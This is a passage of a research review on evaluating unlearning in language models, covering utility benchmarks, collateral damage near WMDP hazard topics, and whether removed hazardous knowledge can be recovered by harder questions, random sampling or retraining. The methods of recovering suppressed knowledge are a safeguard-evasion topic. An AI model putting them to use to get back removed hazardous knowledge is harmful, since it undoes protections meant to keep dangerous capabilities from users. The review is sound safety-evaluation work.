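|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAVIS | 0.764 | 0.0067 | 0.0218 | 0.0323 |
| TOFU | 0.897 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| Harry Potter | 0.694 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 2% noise, the TRAVIS score had fallen by 4%, while the TOFU score had barely changed and the Harry Potter score had not changed. The TOFU score probably held steady because the model had nearly memorized the author profiles, so slight noise rarely changed its most probable next word. TRAVIS may instead overstate the loss, because it rewards the model for reproducing particular wording, so a harmless change of phrasing also lowers the score.

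After three rounds of unlearning Harry Potter books by gradient ascent with a retain prediction loss, the model kept 17% of its original score on related Harry Potter material and 26% of its TRAVIS score. With ALKN it kept 66% and 73%. The Harry Potter score, which had not responded to noise, fell further than the TRAVIS score, presumably because noise disturbs the whole model while unlearning mostly damages knowledge related to its target. A test's response to random noise therefore poorly predicts its response to unlearning.

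A better check would use models whose performance losses researchers already know. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did something similar for measures of forgetting in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 models on a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar material without those facts, then tested how well 12 measures distinguished the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, simple word overlap scored 0.79 and the best measure scored 0.95. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) extends this check to models that also process images. No known study has done the same for measures of utility.

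### Scores that rise after unlearning

On RWKU, Belieni and colleagues measured a utility of 0.497 for the original Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 0.706 after one round of NPO. Utility reached 0.730 after the second round and fell to 0.603 by the fifth. Forgetting four celebrities should not improve a model's knowledge of other people. Belieni and colleagues explain that the retain loss trained the model on questions about the 180 people it was supposed to remember, and that two of the four components of the utility score use those same questions. They describe the rise in most of their runs as slight, although 0.730 is 47% above the original score.

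The extra training can hide a loss of utility. Five rounds of NPO appear to have raised utility by 21% over the original model, but utility was 17% lower than after the second round. A matched control trained only on the retain loss would show how much better the model could have become without unlearning. An easier precaution is to leave some of the 180 people out of the retain set and use only them to measure utility.

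TOFU's utility score overlaps with the retain set in the same way, but no model in that study ended a TOFU round above its original score. The models had already learned the retained authors thoroughly, so more training on them could raise the score only a little. Overlap between training and test data therefore distorts the result most when the original model has the most room to improve.

### Subjects close to the target

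*Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists RMU's effect on the MMLU subjects most closely related to biological and cyber weapons. The last column below shows how much of its accuracy above chance (25%) the model lost.

| Questions | Before RMU | After RMU | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% | 3% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 4% |
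| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 11% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 50% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 97% |

If all 57 subjects count equally, these four account for 0.9 points of the one-point drop in the average. The model lost half of its measurable knowledge of computer security and nearly all of its measurable knowledge of virology.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method "unlearns too much" in these two subjects. They suggest this is partly because the retain set was general Wikipedia text, which didn't indicate which virology to keep. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but the method worked better with a retain set clearly different from the forget set, since training on similar texts could make the model relearn what it was meant to forget.

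Part of the virology loss may be intended. Thaker and colleagues point out that if a retain-test question depends on the material to be removed, successful unlearning should lower the score. To measure unwanted loss of related knowledge, researchers need questions that are closely related to the removed material but clearly safe.

In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) created such "boundary" questions. They sorted WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 topics per field, then had GPT-5.2 write four safe questions on each topic, or 100 per field. The table shows their biology results for Zephyr-7B. ELM trains a model to answer as if it had no expertise in the target, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that conflicts with the retain set.

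| Method | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7% | 98% |
| RMU | 57.6% | 47% |
| ELM | 52.8% | 28% |
| OrthoGrad | 52.7% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 47.4% | 67% |
| NPO | 42.3% | 26% |

RMU lowered accuracy by only about three points even on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, so breaking the MMLU results down by subject would also have missed most of the damage. The choice of benchmark changes how the methods rank, too. SimNPO ranked fourth of the five on MMLU and first on the boundary questions, although it had removed less of the target knowledge than the others.

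The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 98% of the safe biology questions correctly and 66% of the hazardous ones, so the safe questions are probably much easier. Diamant and colleagues chose settings that gave the most forgetting with the least loss on MMLU. Settings chosen to protect boundary knowledge might have preserved more of it. The 51-point drop is still large compared with the standard error, which is at most 5 points with 100 questions.

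Unlearning methods also differ in how far their damage spreads beyond the target topic. *RippleBench* (2025) contains 352,961 questions ordered by how far their topics are from WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy recovered smoothly with distance after unlearning with ELM, but it dropped steeply and stayed low at every distance after TAR or GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss). A broad test such as MMLU would therefore reveal more of the damage from TAR than from ELM, while a test of nearby topics would reveal both.

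The measured damage also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that differ in how entangled their internal representations of the target knowledge are with those of other knowledge. At the same level of forgetting, a weighted form of gradient ascent did about four times as much damage to adjacent knowledge in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. RMU did by far the least damage of the three methods tested, with no clear difference between models. This seems to conflict with the boundary results, possibly because the paper measured damage by prediction loss on adjacent material instead of by answers to questions, and a model can predict a text well but still fail to answer a question about it.

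Some failures are hard to anticipate. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) reports that after gradient ascent with a KL loss, a model answered a question about edible mushrooms by repeating the word "here". After a version of NPO, a model answered a question about catching butterflies with a string of numbers and letters. In the published examples, the unlearned models' answers scored 1 and the original model's answers scored at least 7. These examples were selected for their prominence, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are.

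### Harmless questions with hazardous words in them

Most benchmarks test forgotten and retained material separately. Thaker and colleagues found this structure in 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024. Real requests often mix the two. For example, a doctor might ask whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine, a harmless question about a toxin that could also be used as a weapon.

In an example from *RA²* (2026), a model treated with RMU correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green. When the same question followed a note that it came from a biosecurity review, the model wrote "This is a saaaa". It still had the fact but could not use it in that context. This fits RMU's design, which disrupts how the model processes any text that resembles the hazardous material.

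Thaker and colleagues created the same problem in MMLU by replacing a random wrong option in each question with "SARS-CoV-2". They left out questions containing "except" or "not", where the new option might have been correct. The change should make questions easier, if anything, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did score higher. After RMU, accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by nearly 30 in college biology. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with words drawn from a long list of terms related to the target. Accuracy fell by about 11 points after RMU but hardly changed after gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB. The smaller drop for RMU suggests that the size of the loss depends on which words appear, as "SARS-CoV-2" was especially common in the unlearning data.

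On TOFU, Thaker and colleagues asked about two authors in one prompt, one forgotten and one retained. A model that had never seen the forgotten author invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly, so the task is reasonable. A model trained by DPO to refuse questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. Its score on retained authors was high when the questions were asked separately but fell sharply when they were paired. A model trained with gradient ascent scored lower on separate questions about retained authors, but its score was almost the same on paired ones. A developer who expects mixed requests might therefore choose a method that scores lower on the standard test, which asks each question separately.

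Hu and colleagues also tried paired questions on other benchmarks. They measured how much of the original model's answer to a retained question remained in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent, this share was 31% on a Harry Potter test when the model got the retained question alone, and 14% when a question about Harry Potter came first. The corresponding drops were from 23% to 6% on WMDP and from 25% to 9% on RWKU.

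These figures probably overstate the effect of unlearning, because Hu and colleagues compared both answers with what the original model wrote when it got the retained question alone. They do not report how much the original model's answer changes when it gets two questions. It changes considerably in their published example, where the original model gave a statement about prime numbers when asked only about Euler's theorem, but a different statement when asked about a virus first. Running the original model on the paired questions would separate the effect of adding a question from the damage done by unlearning.

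Context can also raise a model's score. Diamant and colleagues placed example questions with answers before each boundary question. With these examples, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B on the biology questions rose from 28% to 93% if it had been unlearned with ELM. If it had been unlearned with RMU, its accuracy fell from 47% to exactly 25%, which a model would score by always picking the same letter when the correct answers are spread evenly. The ELM model had evidently kept most of the knowledge, but a user who asked a question without examples would rarely have benefited from it.

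### Ceilings and floors

A test shows little when the model answers nearly everything correctly or nearly everything wrong. In a standard model of test results, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability $a$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

Suppose unlearning lowers $a$ by 0.5. The same loss of ability then produces very different drops in the score.

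| Score before | Score after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 96.7% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 |

For a small loss, the drop in the score $P$ is proportional to $P(1-P)$, and the variance of the score is proportional to $P(1-P)/n$ on a test with $n$ questions. The number of questions needed to detect the loss is therefore proportional to $1/\big(P(1-P)\big)$, so a test on which the model scores 98% needs about 13 times as many questions as one on which it scores 50%.

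When a model starts near the maximum score, a benchmark can hide small losses but still shows large ones, such as the fall from 98% to 47% on the boundary questions. A milder method might have noticeably reduced the same knowledge and still left the score at 96%. MMLU suits a model such as Zephyr-7B, which starts at 58%, but would be much less sensitive for a model that answers nearly every question correctly.

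Benchmark floors cause more problems when unlearning is repeated. After one application of RMU, Zephyr-7B's accuracy in virology was already 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A second round could not lower it much further, so a developer who tracked virology might conclude that later rounds are harmless. Several boundary scores are also too close to 25% to rank the methods behind them. In the Harry Potter sequence, two versions of NPO both ended with a utility of zero, which doesn't show whether one model was easier to repair than the other.

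Agent benchmarks can also miss lost performance when their tasks are too hard or too easy. The two environments in APIFlow-Bench that no model ever solved cannot show a loss, and neither can tasks so easy that a damaged agent still completes them. To avoid both problems, a developer can select tasks that the original agent completes about half the time. The developer then needs separate runs for the comparison, because some of the successes in the selection runs will have been luck.

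### Multiple choice, free text and longer work

A multiple-choice test can miss damage to a model's ability to write, because the usual scoring program only compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest as the answer. In an early version of the paper by Li and colleagues, an older method called LLMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 45.2%, while another, SSD, lowered it to 41.5%. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations of several turns, the original model scored 7.33, the SSD model 5.48 and the LLMU model 1.00. LLMU preserved more MMLU accuracy than SSD but left the model unable to hold a conversation.

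Hu and colleagues found an even wider gap. They measured the perplexity of answers to harmless questions, or how improbable the text is under the original model. A perplexity of 1 means every word was fully predictable, and higher values usually mean stranger text. The original model's answers had a perplexity of 1.4.

| Method, unlearning WMDP topics | Perplexity of answers to harmless questions |
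|---|---|
| SCRUB | 2.4 |
| NPO | 101 |
| Gradient ascent | 108 |
| NPO with retain KL loss | 447 |

All four unlearned models scored between 57% and 60% on MMLU, so multiple-choice accuracy showed almost no sign of damage. An answer with high perplexity can still be useful to a person. A model treated with gradient ascent and a KL loss scattered strings of slashes and asterisks through its statement of Euler's theorem, and a patient reader could still have recovered most of it, but a program that expects a valid tool call could not use output corrupted in this way.

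There is less evidence on reasoning. The clearest comparison is still the simplified version of FIT, which did far more damage on GSM8K than on MMLU. Reasoning models add a difficulty because they write out their reasoning before answering. In an example from *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), a model treated with RMU began reasoning normally about a virology question, then chose the wrong option. That question was in the forget set, but a developer would need to check both the reasoning and the answer on retained material too.

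Chen and colleagues found that a large loss on retained facts could disappear once the model had tools. No known study compares knowledge questions, coding and multi-step tasks after the same unlearning, so researchers cannot yet say how many MMLU points correspond to a given loss in an agent's success rate.

### The case for standard benchmarks

Standard benchmarks still help readers compare methods. When every team invents its own test, readers can't tell whether a new method is better or its test is easier. Dorna and colleagues found that the formulation of a method often differed between benchmarks. Researchers had used one version of NPO on TOFU and another on MUSE, for example, and had introduced RMU only for WMDP. A shared test with fixed prompts also stops researchers from choosing the wording that makes their method look best. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) uses MMLU with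 standard prompts and scoring as a "sanity check" on general ability.

Multiple-choice tests are also precise and easy to score. A program can score them without a human or another language model as judge, which matters to a developer who tests after each of 20 rounds. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is around 0.4 points, compared with about 5 points for 100 boundary questions. The boundary questions are enough to detect a collapse near the target but not a loss of three points, while MMLU is large enough to detect a general loss of that size.

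But studies that use the same test may still combine its scores differently. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. RMU came second overall but had the lowest utility, at 0.61 on a scale where the original model scores 1. On MMLU, RMU had looked nearly harmless. Part of the difference may come from the utility score, which includes how fluent the model's answers are on the forget set. RMU tends to produce gibberish there, and MMLU doesn't test those answers. NPO had a utility of 0.99 but an overall score of only 0.15, because it did badly on privacy. Dorna and colleagues warn that combining the scores another way can produce a very different ranking.

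Methods can also succeed on a popular benchmark without working elsewhere. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches TOFU questions and answers for the full names of forgotten authors and refuses when it finds one. It handled at least 99.7% of the forget set and all of the retain set correctly, without any unlearning. The ECO method used a classifier to recognize hazardous questions in WMDP. The testing program began many MMLU questions with a phrase naming a "college" subject, and the classifier had learned to rely on that word. Without the phrase, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing between the two categories.

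### A suitable set of tests

The evidence favours keeping a standard test and adding a few others that cover what it misses.

| Test | Loss it can reveal | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU or a similar broad test | General loss of knowledge | Report each subject as well as the average |
| Safe questions close to the target | Local damage | Have experts check them, and use several hundred |
| Harmless questions with words from the target | Failures triggered by context | Run the original model on the same prompts |
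| Written answers and mathematics problems | Gibberish and broken reasoning | Read a sample of the full output |
| Complete agent tasks | Failed tool use, refusals and uncorrected errors | Separate target tasks from other tasks |

All of these tests need to compare the unlearned model with the original model and a matched control. Developers should keep the test questions out of the retain set and not use them to choose settings. Questions that the original model gets right about half the time are the most informative, provided that the score can still fall after several rounds of unlearning.

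With repeated unlearning, accuracy on safe questions near the first target may drop again when the developer removes a related target in the fourth round, so these questions are worth keeping in every later test. If material in a utility test later becomes a target, the developer also has to remove those questions from the earlier scores. Otherwise, intended forgetting would look like lost capability. Running every agent task after every round may be too expensive. The developer can run short tests of written answers and tool calls between full evaluations, since the MMLU score alone could stay almost constant while an agent stops working.

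## Whether the measured safety gain lasts

Losing five points of task success may be acceptable if the model no longer has the hazardous knowledge, but not if a user can get it back by asking differently. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested unlearned models with harder questions, and Microsoft Research publicized the results in November 2026. Standard tests had suggested almost perfect forgetting, but under the harder questions the models still produced most of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove.

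### Forgetting under harder questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B on all of TOFU's invented authors and then removed two of them (40 questions). They compared four methods that change the model's weights, including AltPO, which trains the model away from the true answer and towards plausible alternatives.

The researchers then asked for the same facts in eight adversarial styles, which gave 320 results per method. A second language model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and the researchers counted any score above 0.2 as a recovery.

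| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.500 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.497 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.484 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.495 | 84.3% |

SimNPO had the best forget quality, but NPO had the lowest recovery rate. That reversal depends on six results out of 320, so it could easily be chance. So could RMU's 3-point improvement on the original model. The other three methods probably made recovery harder, but only by 12 to 15 points.

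Forget quality is a p-value, so a score near 1 means only that the test found no difference from a model that never saw the two authors. With just 40 questions, that is weak evidence. For two methods that leave the weights unchanged, forget quality fell from 0.27 and 0.41 with 40 questions to below 0.01 with 400, perhaps partly because a larger test detects smaller differences. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO still scored at least 0.94 with 400 questions, so a small test does not explain their high scores. The models they produce do resemble one that never saw the authors when the questions are ordinary.

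The recovery rates are hard to interpret because the study gives no rate for the never-trained model. That model would invent answers, and the judge sometimes counts invented answers as leaks. For example, an unlearned model made up jobs for an author's parents and received a score of 0.74. A human checked ten responses and found no leak in four, but the judge had counted two of those four as leaks. It also missed one real leak.

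Let $R_0$ be the recovery rate of the original model, $R_u$ that of the unlearned model and $R_n$ that of a never-trained model. The share of the possible safety gain that survives the harder test is

$$\frac{R_0 - R_u}{R_0 - R_n}.$$

For NPO, this share is 17% if a never-trained model would score zero and 53% if it would score 60%. The study therefore shows that much of the forgetting was fragile, but not exactly how much.

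*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports that another adversarial test on the same 40 questions completely undid SimNPO's forgetting. Even ordinary use can be a harder test than a benchmark. Benchmarks often record only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, but deployed models usually pick words partly at random. *Leak@k* reports that almost all existing methods leak under this sampling. An agent calls the model at every step, so a rare leak has many chances to occur. The agent may also find the forgotten fact in its memory or through a search tool.

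Multiple-choice tests can overstate forgetting too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some of the models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. The researchers also compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. By that measure, 14 of 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

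### Relearning

Further training can bring back knowledge that questioning an unlearned model does not reveal. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on a small, loosely related data set could reverse unlearning. Outsiders can retrain a model if its weights are public or the developer offers a retraining service. Relearning could also happen by accident, since developers often continue to train an agent on new tasks. Repeated unlearning also involves further training, because each later round trains the model with a retain loss.

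Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some of these tests teach the model substantial new information. Even a model that had truly forgotten a fact would answer correctly after being taught it again. They add that results vary considerably between tasks, so a method that resists relearning on one benchmark may not on another.

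Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger designed a test in 2024 that avoids much of this problem. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元. Since the retraining could not have taught the models these facts, they must have kept much of the knowledge targeted for removal.

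### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied relearning after as many as 100 unlearning requests. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores the original performance. They call it irreversible, in the strict sense, if it persists through retraining and affects only the forget set. If the model also permanently loses abilities it was meant to retain, they call it irreversible catastrophic forgetting.

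The table shows how accurately Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, predicted text after 100 requests and then after retraining. The original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. The high learning rate was six times the low one.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% |
| Gradient ascent, high | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
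| NPO, low | 51.0% → 82.7% | 52.3% → 65.5% |
| NPO, high | 37.8% → 57.0% | 37.9% → 45.6% |
| NPO with retain KL loss, low | 77.6% → 83.8% | 64.3% → 65.6% |
| NPO with retain KL loss, high | 64.3% → 60.7% | 55.9% → 54.2% |

At the low learning rate, retraining removed both the safety gain and the capability loss. All three models ended with higher accuracy on the forget set than they had originally, so retraining must have taught them some of that text again, as Feng and colleagues would expect. But re-teaching is a poor explanation for the recovery on the retain set, because the models improved on retained text after training on the forget set. Much of the apparent collapse under gradient ascent was therefore temporary.

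At the high learning rate, part of the forgetting lasted, but so did a similar share of the damage to the retain set. After retraining, accuracy with gradient ascent was still 97% below its original level on both sets. With NPO, it was 28% below on the forget set and 30% below on the retain set. With the KL loss, the figures were 23% and 17%, so the lasting forgetting was slightly more selective but still far from confined to the target.

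Repeated unlearning can also make a reversible loss permanent. The researchers used gradient ascent to make Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on GSM8K, which started at 80.1%. After six unlearning requests, accuracy was zero, and retraining restored it to 77.8%. After 100 requests at the same learning rate, accuracy was also zero, but retraining had no effect. The scores after unlearning therefore did not show which loss could be reversed.

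The difference did show in the models' activations. For each layer $i$, the researchers found the main direction $\mathbf{c}_i$ along which its activations vary, then compared the directions before and after unlearning:

$$\text{similarity}_i = \cos\!\big(\mathbf{c}_i^{\text{original}},\, \mathbf{c}_i^{\text{unlearned}}\big).$$

A similarity near 1 means that the layer still varies in the same way. In reversible cases, the similarity stayed high or recovered after retraining, while in irreversible cases it fell in many layers and stayed low. Three other measures of internal change showed the same pattern.

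Xu and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which unlearning adds a change $E_i$ to the weights $W_i$ of each layer. Ignoring the nonlinear steps, two layers give

$$(W_2 + E_2)(W_1 + E_1) = W_2W_1 + E_2W_1 + W_2E_1 + E_2E_1.$$

The products of changes accumulate if unlearning changes many layers, but if it changes only one, the last term is zero and the rest of the network is intact. A small change near the output can therefore ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its knowledge in place. This account fits the measurements, but it does not show that lasting removal has to damage other abilities. It suggests that a method for lasting removal without such damage would need to make deep changes that affect only the target.

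### Unlearning in layers

Layered unlearning tries to make forgetting more durable by unlearning in stages. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set. Retraining on any part of the set would then switch off the suppression for all of it.

Suppose the forget set has three parts, A, B and C. In the first stage, the developer unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second stage unlearns A and B and keeps C, and the third unlearns all three. With $k$ parts $F_1, \dots, F_k$, a retain set $R$ and any unlearning method $U$, stage $i$ is

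$$\theta_i = U\big(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k\big).$$

The model has to suppress A without suppressing B, so it should develop a separate mechanism for suppressing A. That mechanism should stay active if someone later retrains the model on C.

The researchers divided WMDP into three random parts and unlearned them from Zephyr-7B. They retrained the model on one part, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text, and tested it on each of the others. The table shows accuracy averaged over all six combinations of retraining and test parts. Lower accuracy means more durable forgetting, and guessing would score 25%.

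| Method | After retraining on questions | After retraining on text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% |

Layering lowered recovery by about nine points for SimNPO, whether the retraining used questions or text. For RMU, it lowered recovery by four points with questions and by less than one with text. Layered RMU did better than layered SimNPO by three points with questions but worse by five with text.

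RMU's results depend strongly on order, which the averages don't show. Retraining on questions from C brought accuracy on A to 43% after ordinary RMU but only 26% after layered RMU. After retraining on A, however, accuracy on C was higher with layering, at 50% against 45%. A developer using layered RMU should probably put the most dangerous material first.

If each stage processes the whole forget set, either to unlearn it or to keep it, three stages take about three times as long as one. Qian and colleagues also had to tune every stage carefully. The model has to separate every pair of parts, and the number of pairs, $k(k-1)/2$ for $k$ parts, grows from 3 with three parts to 190 with twenty. The researchers accepted any model that lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on the retain set. This limit is loose enough that some of the added durability could come from greater damage to the model,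 so comparing models with equal accuracy on the retain set would be more convincing.

Layered unlearning resembles the repeated rounds in earlier experiments, but the developer has to know the whole forget set at the start, because the first stage trains the model to keep the material that later stages will remove. The method therefore suits a known body of hazardous knowledge, but not deletion requests that arrive over time.

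### Distilling the unlearned model

In distillation, a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first used it to test whether matching the right outputs is enough to make forgetting last. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs were practically the same.

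The matched model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained from random weights on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The pattern was the same when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. This is a serious problem for forget quality, because even a perfect match in outputs would not show that the knowledge was gone.

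Developers do not normally have a never-trained model to copy, but an unlearned model can take its place as the teacher. Its suppressed knowledge hardly appears in its outputs, so a new student has little opportunity to learn it. Training a student from nothing is expensive, however. The researchers' method, UNDO (short for "unlearn, noise, distil on outputs"), starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

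$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to replace. At $\alpha = 0$ the student is the unlearned model, and at $\alpha = 1$ none of the old weights remain. More damage removes more hidden knowledge, but the student then needs more training to recover its useful abilities.

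At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for that retraining, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the original training data. On the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO also gave a better trade-off between retained performance and resistance to relearning than the other methods tested. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues claim only that it was competitive.

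Distillation does not fix the flaws of a poorly unlearned teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the model unlearned with RMU had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division. With a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible on the forget set, these scores were 80% and 1.3%. The RMU student was also less resistant to relearning. Much of the capability loss therefore still depends on the first unlearning step, and a developer who distils after several harmful rounds would pass their combined damage on to the student.

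Distilling after every monthly round would also take 7 to 10 times as much computation over a year as one full retraining. Suppressing new targets as requests arrive and distilling once a year would take less, but each removal would stay easy to reverse until the model was distilled. Companies that already distil their models to make them cheaper to run could add unlearning before that step with little extra computation.

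For agents, the student would need to learn from complete trajectories as well as ordinary text, since it could otherwise lose skills such as calling tools and correcting errors. The experiments on language and arithmetic do not test this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) instead filters the data before training, so the developer does not have to remove the knowledge later, but this works only for hazards the developer has identified in advance.

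### Cost per point of safety gain

A method that loses little utility per point of safety gain on an ordinary test can lose much more per point when the gain is measured after retraining. In this invented example, the original model scores 65% on hazardous questions and guessing would score 25%, so the largest possible gain is 40 points. The last two columns divide the utility lost by the gain.

| Method | Utility lost | Gain on the ordinary test | Gain after retraining | Cost per 10 points, ordinary test | Cost per 10 points, after retraining |
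|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 32 points | 4 points | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 points | 30 points | 20 points | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| C | 33 points | 40 points | 40 points | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Method A loses about a third as much task performance as B per point of safety gain on the ordinary test, but twice as much per point when the gain is measured after retraining. Which comparison to use depends on the threat. If nobody outside the company can retrain the model and the developer doesn't plan to, A could be the better choice, provided its safety gain also holds up under difficult questions.

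Method C, which represents a collapsed model, has the largest and most durable gain because a model that can't answer anything doesn't reveal hazardous knowledge. The harshest gradient-ascent run on Yi-6B is a real example, with accuracy of zero on both sets and about 2% after retraining. 王 (2026), in *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？*, reports another from a team at Hefei University of Technology. After unlearning, a model that also processes images repeated a single word when asked which city a person lived in, and gave the same word when asked the colour of the person's hair in a photograph. The team therefore scores whether answers make sense separately from whether they reveal private facts.

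Developers should set a limit on lost utility before they compare methods by utility lost per point of safety gained. They also need to measure the loss and the gain on the same final model. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent at the low learning rate, brief retraining left almost no loss on retained text, but it also restored everything the model was supposed to forget.
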